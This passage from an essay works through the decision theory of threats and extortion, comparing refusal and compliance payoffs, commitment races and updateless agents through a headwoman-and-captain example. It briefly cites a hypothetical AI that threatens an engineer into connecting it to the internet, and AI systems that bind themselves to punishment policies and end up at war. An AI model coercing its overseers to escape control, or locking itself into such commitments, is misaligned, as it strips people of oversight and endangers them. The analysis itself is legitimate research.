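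In the message version, a target that refuses faces a commitment if a responsive agent misjudges it or if the agent is unconditional. This happens with probability r(1 − a) + u, and the target then loses *h*. A target that gives in when threatened faces a commitment with probability ra + u, and then loses *d*. Refusing is the better policy when:

[r(1 − a) + u]h < [ra + u]d

With the example's numbers, this compares 3.5 with 6.1. Rearranging the terms separates the two kinds of agent:

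u(h − d) < r[ad − (1 − a)h]

The left side is a refuser's extra loss to unconditional agents, 1.6 in the example, and the right side is its saving against responsive agents, 4.2. Refusing reduces losses to responsive agents only if the odds that a prediction is right, a/(1 − a), are greater than h/d. In the example the harm is five times the demand, so even if no agent is unconditional, refusing helps only if responsive agents predict correctly more than five times out of six.

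The table shows where refusal stops paying when one number changes and the others stay fixed.

| | Value in the example | Refusal stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an unconditional agent | 0.02 | above 0.0525 |
| Probability of a responsive agent | 0.30 | below about 0.11 |
| Accuracy of responsive agents | 0.95 | below about 0.88 |
| Harm | 100 | above about 174 |
| Cost of the demand | 20 | below about 11.5 |

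In the no-message version, refusing is better than complying unless the probability of an unconditional agent exceeds 0.185, because complying loses 20 every time, not only when there is a commitment.

The limit of 0.0525 leaves little room for error. Suppose a target thinks *u* is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.10. Both sides of the condition change in proportion to *u*, so the target can use the average, 0.055. This is above the limit, so the target should adopt the policy of giving in. It would need a long time to correct its estimate from experience. A village that always refuses hears of an oath about once in 29 years if *u* is 0.02, and about once in 15 years if *u* is 0.0525.

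A refuser who hears of a commitment should put the probability that the agent is unconditional at about 57%, compared with 7% for a complier. The refuser's figure is u / [r(1 − a) + u], so it rises as prediction improves, reaching 87% at 99% accuracy and 100% with perfect prediction. Better prediction makes refusal a more valuable policy, but it also makes a refuser who hears of a commitment more confident that no policy it adopted could have prevented the commitment. Someone who takes that news into account when deciding will want to comply, and a distant agent may be able to exploit this.

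### Committing without looking

A responsive agent that foresees refusal gives up and gains nothing. It might do better by deciding not to predict the target, so that the target's resolve can't deter it. Suppose the distant agent commits to the threat without predicting, gains 20 units from each target that complies, and loses 10 units by carrying out the harm on each target that refuses. It profits if more than a third of the targets comply.

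In Baumann's main example, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and has a button that would destroy $10,000 of his money at a cost of $500 to her. She too profits only if more than a third of such targets comply. Baumann then gives Bob a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it after an attack, carrying out the threat costs Alice $2,500, and she breaks even only if about 71% of targets comply. A target that can never reach the distant agent cannot retaliate like this, so it can make threats unprofitable only by refusing.

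Suppose a target refuses agents that looked ahead but gives in to those that committed without looking, on the grounds that refusing could never have deterred them. With perfect prediction, the gains and losses are as follows:

| | Agent commits only if it foresees compliance | Agent commits without looking |
|---|---|---|
| Target refuses every threat | Target 0, agent 0 | Target −100, agent −10 |
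| Target gives in to agents that didn't look | Target 0, agent 0 | Target −20, agent +20 |

Agents should look first if targets refuse every threat, but they should stop looking if targets give in to agents that didn't look. The top left and bottom right of the table are both *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its policy alone.

In the forum post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, Samin argues that a target should treat an agent that has made itself unresponsive like any other threatener, even if it now behaves like a stone with "Threat" written on it. One reader objected that a driver would surely swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car. If so, agents have an incentive to pass themselves off as boulders. Another reader noted that an agent could send someone with no authority to negotiate, much as companies employ customer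 service staff to send people away with nothing.

Samin answers that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody put there because drivers swerve. To follow this rule, the headwoman would have to know why the captain swore without considering her. He may burn villages because of an old grudge, in which case her policy makes no difference to him. Or he may have chosen not to consider her because he had heard that villages give in to captains who don't consider them. In that case he was responding to what villages do in general, which a single stubborn village hardly changes unless its choice is linked to those of many others.

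### Does either side have a claim to go first?

Both sides would like to fix their policy first and leave the other to adapt, which could lead to a race to commit. Selten's test can't determine who should win that race, because it favours whichever side has already bound itself. If a machine will carry out the threat, refusing isn't worth it for the target when the time comes, but threatening isn't worth it for the agent if the target has already made itself unable to comply.

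A commenter on Samin's post said that, at least at first sight, the two sides face a symmetric problem, since each has to decide whether its strategy should depend on the other's. A target may want to refuse no matter what the threatener does, because this gives threateners a reason to leave it alone. A threatener may likewise want to threaten no matter what the target does, because this gives targets a reason to give in.

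Myerson uses a game with the same difficulty to explain property rights. Two people can each claim an asset worth 99 or leave it to the other, and if both claim it, they fight and each loses 1. In one equilibrium the first person claims the asset and the second defers, and in another they swap roles. If they cannot tell who should defer, there is also an equilibrium in which each claims it with probability 0.99. They then fight 98% of the time and gain nothing on average.

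Following Schelling, Myerson thinks that custom, history or a shared idea of justice can lead people to one equilibrium. Selten and the economist John Harsanyi spent years looking for a rule that would choose a single equilibrium from the payoffs alone. Schelling replied that any theorist's rule would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. If everyone expects villages to refuse, captains won't bother to threaten them, but if everyone expects villages to pay, it will be safer for villages to pay. Islanders and raiders might arrive at one of these expectations through their shared history, but a target and a distant agent that have never met would have to arrive at the same one by reasoning alone.

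Baumann gives one reason why agents might settle on refusal. Extortion leaves the parties worse off overall, so agents that don't know whether they will be threateners or victims have an interest in preventing it. An updateless agent might still reason this way after finding itself in a position to threaten. But an agent that reasons from its present position and is confident it will only ever make threats has no such interest.

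Better prediction doesn't clearly favour the threatener or the target. Baumann considers two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target would refuse, and so make no threat. But it seems just as plausible that the threatener would commit in a way the target could verify, and that the target would foresee this and give in.

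Baumann reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can bind itself and rely on the better predictor to notice, which is like being able to move first. On the night before any trader arrives, this favours the headwoman, since the captain can foresee her resolve but she can't see his oath. A trader who brings reliable news of oaths reduces her advantage, because the captain can then count on her learning of his.

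Baumann gives the example of an AI system that can predict people perfectly but is opaque to them. By this argument, the people would have the advantage, but only if they could really bind themselves. In another example, an AI threatens an engineer to make him connect it to the internet. Baumann suspects that most people who hadn't prepared would give in.

### Giving in some of the time

A target that always refuses suffers badly when someone commits to a threat anyway. Samin describes a less harmful policy, based on Yudkowsky's solution to a problem about dividing money. One person proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Suppose both regard $5 each as fair, but the proposer offers $4. The responder should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets $6 a little less than five times out of six, averaging just under $5, so she would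 have done better to make the fair offer. The responder still gets $4 most of the time.

The same method works for threats. If the target gives in with probability *p*, a distant agent that gains 20 from compliance and loses 10 by carrying out the harm can expect:

20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10

This is below zero as long as *p* is less than 1/3. In the message version, suppose that responsive agents can tell what *p* is and commit only if they expect a profit, with the same 5% error rate as before. The target's average losses are then as follows:

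| Policy on hearing of a commitment | Chance of a commitment | Loss when there is one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0.035 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Give in slightly less than 1/3 of the time | 0.035 | 73.3 | 2.6 |
| Give in slightly more than 1/3 of the time | 0.305 | 73.3 | 22.4 |
| Always give in | 0.305 | 20 | 6.1 |

Giving in slightly less than a third of the time deters the same agents as always refusing, and it loses less to those that commit anyway. It remains better than always giving in until the probability of an unconditional agent reaches about 0.086, compared with 0.0525 for always refusing. But a target that gives in slightly too often does far worse than under any other policy in the table, because nearly every responsive agent commits and the target still refuses about two thirds of the time.

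A target therefore needs a good estimate of the threatener's payoffs. If the agent would lose 5 units by carrying out the harm, rather than 10, the limit is 0.20, and a target that gives in a third of the time loses 22.4 on average. Samin advises a target that knows nothing about the payoffs to refuse, and one that knows a little to give in rarely enough to be sure of staying below the limit. A target that thought the agent's loss might be anywhere from 5 to 10 could give in slightly less than 20% of the time and lose about 2.9 on average. A distant agent that nobody has met might lose almost nothing by carrying out the harm, so the safe policy is to refuse almost always. If the agent would enjoy carrying out the harm, no value of *p* would deter it.

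One reader of the post asked whether anyone had formalized the underlying decision theory well enough to derive these results, and another recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem. A proposer who can make repeated offers can also exploit the policy. If the responder accepts a $9-to-$1 split half the time and otherwise gets a second offer of $5 each, the proposer averages $7. A distant agent that can't send messages can't make a second offer.

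The threatener might, however, be able to predict the result of the target's dice roll. It could then commit exactly when the roll would lead the target to give in. The target would lose as much as a complier a third of the time and as much as a refuser otherwise, an average of about 4.4, so it would do better to refuse every time.

The dice also help only a target who will act on the result. Two times out of three, a headwoman who has heard of an oath would have to leave the beach empty and lose 100 units. If she follows CDT or EDT and hasn't bound herself, she will ignore the dice and carry down the grain, and a captain who knows this will treat her as someone who always gives in.

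## Whether thinking further about the threatener protects the target

The headwoman carries the grain down because a trader has told her about the captain's oath. The night before the trader lands, she doesn't know about it. Thinking harder about the captain that night might not make the village safer, as she may hope, because if she understood him well enough, she could work out that he had sworn. She would then face the same choice as if the trader had already told her.

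Suppose the target in the no-message version can find out by reasoning alone whether the distant agent has committed. A target that follows EDT and stops reasoning before it reaches the answer refuses, and loses 3.5 units on average. If it reaches the answer and gives in to any commitment it finds, responsive agents foresee this and it loses 6.1 units on average, like the headwoman who expected a trader. She could pay to keep the trader away, but she can't forget a conclusion she has already reached.

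If Yudkowsky's objection to distant threats is right, a target that can't tell a real commitment from a pretended one loses only 2 on average by refusing. If the target learns to tell them apart, it gives responsive agents a reason to commit that they didn't have before.

### Commitment races

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. One driver's payoffs might be:

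| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 0 | −10 |
| She goes straight | 10 | −100 |

If she can't tell what he will do, she should go straight only if she is more than 90% sure he will swerve. But if she throws her steering wheel out the window and he sees it, his best reply is to swerve, and she gains 10.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this trick creates a general danger. He has in mind agents that choose only by the consequences they expect from now on, and don't care whether someone else's bad behaviour produced their present options. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than philosophers usually give the word. The argument runs as follows:

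1. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if giving in now costs it less than resisting, unless it has a reputation to protect.
2. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate.
3. So an agent that binds itself before learning what the other has done can steer an agent that binds itself later.
4. Each agent therefore wants to bind itself early, before it learns anything that would make it yield.
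5. If both do this in ignorance of each other, their commitments may clash, as when both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment.

How "early" an agent binds itself depends on how little it has learned about the other by then, not on the clock. The captain swore weeks ago, but the headwoman can still be first in this sense if she decides to refuse before working out anything about his oath, and if he foresaw that she would.

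The pressure to fix a policy early is strongest on agents that others can model. If distant agents can follow the target's thinking, it can't bluff, and each further step of reasoning may show them that it would give in. Fixing a policy early also helps somewhat, because they can see the policy and adjust to it. A target that no one can model doesn't get this benefit from committing silently.

An agent that commits early also commits with less knowledge. Kokotajlo recalls a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things could have gone very badly if she had been able to bind herself to carry out the threat.

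More sophisticated agents can make a similar mistake. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think about game theory for a while, then commit to punishing bullies severely. One regards any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and the second system values every unit while the first has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the second system about 67 and the first about 33. If each insists on its share under its own standard, they demand about 117 units in total, and each regards the other as the bully. They end up at war, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

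Kokotajlo argues that even if clever agents foresaw this problem and weighed the benefits of further thought, the advantage of going first would still push them to commit sooner than they otherwise should. Each gains by not waiting, even though they would all do better if everyone waited. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, but he says he once resolved to be updateless from then on and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

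### Declining to act on a calculation

*Logical facts* are facts that an agent can work out by calculation, without observing anything. An updateless agent can treat them like observations and keep to its earlier policy after learning them.

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) uses a bet on a distant digit of pi. Suppose a stranger will ask you for $100 if the digit is even. If it is odd, he will pay you $1,000, but only if you would have paid him had it been even. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450. If you then calculate that the digit is even, you learn that you could never have won the $1,000, and most people would keep their money. An agent that is updateless about logical facts pays, because it chose its policy when either answer still seemed possible.

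A target that knew a distant agent's code could treat the statement "it has committed" like the digit. It might work out that the agent has committed and still refuse, because refusing was the better policy before it did the calculation.

One commenter on Soto's essay argued that such an agent should never fear information, since it can always do what its more ignorant self would have wanted. Soto agrees that it needn't avoid learning. But it must decide in advance which information to act on, and it can decide wrongly. It can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then choosing what to use, because that choice would depend on everything it had learned, including the oath.

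An agent with limited computing power works out logical facts a few at a time, so it has to choose how much to think before fixing its policy. Suppose a target settles on refusal before it has considered how common unconditional agents are. If their probability is 0.10 rather than 0.02, the target loses 11.5 on average by refusing, but would lose 7.7 if it found out about commitments and gave in to them. But if it thinks for too long, it may discover the commitment before it has decided how to respond. It must also use the hunches it hopes to improve to judge when to stop thinking, because a better judgement would take more thought.

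### When starting beliefs differ

Soto argues that being updateless won't necessarily let very capable agents escape these races, as some people hope it will, because an updateless policy is only as good as the beliefs the agent held when it fixed the policy.

Suppose two updateless drivers are each initially 95% sure that the other will swerve. Going straight is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to each, and swerving is worth −0.5. Both therefore adopt a policy of going straight, and both lose 100. Neither made an error by its own standard. If one had waited to learn about the other, it would have swerved and lost only 10, but its policy was designed to prevent it from responding to what it learned.

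A driver might become this confident if she supposes that the other driver will simulate her and choose his best reply. She may also suppose that if she simulates him, he will notice and become more aggressive, so she decides not to simulate him. There would be no race if she thought his choice was independent of hers. Soto accepts that the beliefs needed for a crash are rather strange, but he worries that an AI system might hold them early on, before it has examined them.

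The commenter proposed another response to a driver who has committed to going straight, which is to go straight often enough that he would have done better to cooperate. This resembles Yudkowsky's method of rejecting unfair offers some of the time. Soto asks why this policy should persuade the other driver, who may have decided to punish any idea of fairness that differs too much from his own. He thinks practical measures could greatly reduce the problem, but that no general method will work from every set of starting beliefs.

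### Agents that share a decision theory

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes the problem of securing cooperation from the problem of choosing among cooperative outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, and programs that read each other's code can secure cooperation. In bargaining, several outcomes are better for both sides than a fight, but the sides disagree about which to choose. Better technology for keeping agreements doesn't resolve this disagreement, so capable agents wouldn't necessarily reach the same fair terms even if they all followed FDT.

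He then examines a common proposal to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. He thinks this reliably prevents conflict only if one of two assumptions holds.

One claim is that nearly all capable agents follow the same decision procedure, so when one adopts the fair policy, the others do too. But two agents can accept the same decision theory and still describe a problem differently, notice different evidence and calculate with different shortcuts. Experience won't necessarily lead them to bargain the same way, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponent, and they may have dealt with different ones.

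The other assumption is that the opponent will look at the fair policy and choose the best reply to it. DiGiovanni questions this, because the opponent can refuse to adapt for the same reason the fair agent does, which is fear of exploitation. Two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands are again playing a game of chicken in which both move at once.

The headwoman and the captain could end up in this conflict even if both followed FDT. Suppose he would gain 20 units from compliance and lose 10 by burning the village, as in the earlier example, and thinks 40% of villages give in to a captain who swears without considering them. Swearing is then worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2 to him. She thinks she has only a 4% chance of meeting such a captain, which is low enough for refusal to be her better policy. He swears and she refuses, so he burns the village. She loses 100 units and he loses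 10. They disagree about how captains and villages behave, and following FDT doesn't settle that disagreement.

DiGiovanni nevertheless expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. Fair demands are safer than aggressive ones because more agents will accept them. He objects to people treating the avoidance of conflict as guaranteed.

### Does anything force agents to hurry?

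*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), takes the opposite view. The post argues that an agent has only two deadlines. It must commit before it learns the other side's commitment by simulating it, and before its own reasoning becomes too long for the other side to simulate. Neither deadline calls for a rash decision, because the agent decides when to start simulating, and the second deadline is remote if the other side has a computer the size of a galaxy.

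The post also casts doubt on stories in which a very simple agent wins because everyone can see that it will never give in. An agent that simple either is as powerless as a rock or was built by something cleverer. In the second case, the real negotiation is with its maker, who had time to think.

Agents can also make commitments that do limited damage when they clash. In the post's example, each side commits to a share of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. If both claim 51%, each first destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. Each then destroys a further half a point of the other's share for every point by which it falls short of its own 51%. If x is what each ends up with:

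x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x)

The solution is 47, so each side loses only a few points over a small disagreement. The second penalty discourages greed. Without it, a side could claim 70% in case the other was timid, and still keep 49% if it wasn't. But with the penalty, two sides that each claimed 60% would be left with 20% each. The captain's threat isn't gradual in this way, because he either burns the village or doesn't.

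The claim about deadlines is less convincing for a target that can't tell how long the other side has been thinking. A distant agent may have stopped long ago, with only a rough model of the target, so it could have foreseen a short, simple line of reasoning but not a long one. If the agent assumes compliance whenever it can't follow the target's reasoning to the end, a target that refuses loses 3.5 on average when the agent could follow and 30.5 when it couldn't. If the target is 90% confident that the agent could follow a short argument for refusal, and 60% confident about a long one, its expected loss is 6.2 after the short argument and 14.3 after the long one. The longer argument would have to improve the target's policy by at least 8.1 units to be worthwhile. The target therefore has a reason to stop early even though nobody has set a time limit, but it can't find out how early without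 learning more about the agent.

The other deadline is also harder to control than it looks. The post's author soon added that the solution works only if both sides can finish choosing their commitments without accidentally imagining each other too accurately, and gave it a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author described a potentially fatal flaw. A sensible agent might make an exception and yield to opponents that bound themselves before they could have known about the exception, since yielding avoids a crash and doesn't seem to encourage others to bind themselves too. But then agents that bind themselves without thinking about how others will respond would win after all, and the race could begin again.

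A reader of the post replied that refusing punishes the earlier decision to become immovable, not the rock itself. If most rocks in such games were once unfair bargainers, agents would learn to suspect all of them. The author thought this might be right even for bargainers too simple to simulate anyone, because a complex mind may rely on simple rules that a simpler mind can anticipate. The reply therefore depends on the kind of link between unequal minds that sceptics doubt.

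### What to think about before any message arrives

In the no-message case, it matters whether the fact a target wants to learn depends on what others expect the target to do. The headwoman's decision tonight doesn't change what proportion of captains burn villages out of spite or how well a captain judges character, so learning these things can only improve her choice. But whether this captain has sworn can depend on what she was expected to do, because a responsive captain decides whether to swear by predicting her response.

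Even then, discovering the oath weakens her position only if she would give in to it. A target that will refuse in any case still loses 3.5 on average, however much it finds out. For a target that would give in, the value of finding out depends on whether anyone can foresee this:

| | Refuses without finding out | Finds out and gives in to any commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive agents predict the target with 95% accuracy | 3.5 | 6.1 |
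| The same agents only guess, and commit half the time | 17 | 3.4 |

In the first row, finding out leaves the target 2.6 units worse off, because responsive agents commit more often when they expect the target to find out and yield. If the probability of an unconditional agent were above the earlier limit of 0.0525, the target would do better to find out even in this case. In the second row, no agent is responding to the target, so finding out leaves it 13.6 units better off.

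A person who worries about a distant mind she has only imagined belongs in the second row, except that she can't model it well enough to make the discovery. Thinking about it longer won't give away any leverage either, because the mind isn't adjusting its plans to her thoughts. She has no reason to rush to vow that she'll refuse, and can take her time considering whether the threat makes sense at all.

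By contrast, an AI system whose code others can run has reason to study how distant agents behave in general, and to settle how it would respond to a commitment before trying to work out whether a particular agent has made one. The headwoman falls between the two, since the captain knows islanders well but can't follow her every thought. She can safely ask the old sailor what captains are like. If she doubts that she could stick to a refusal after learning of an oath, she should not try to work out what this captain swore.
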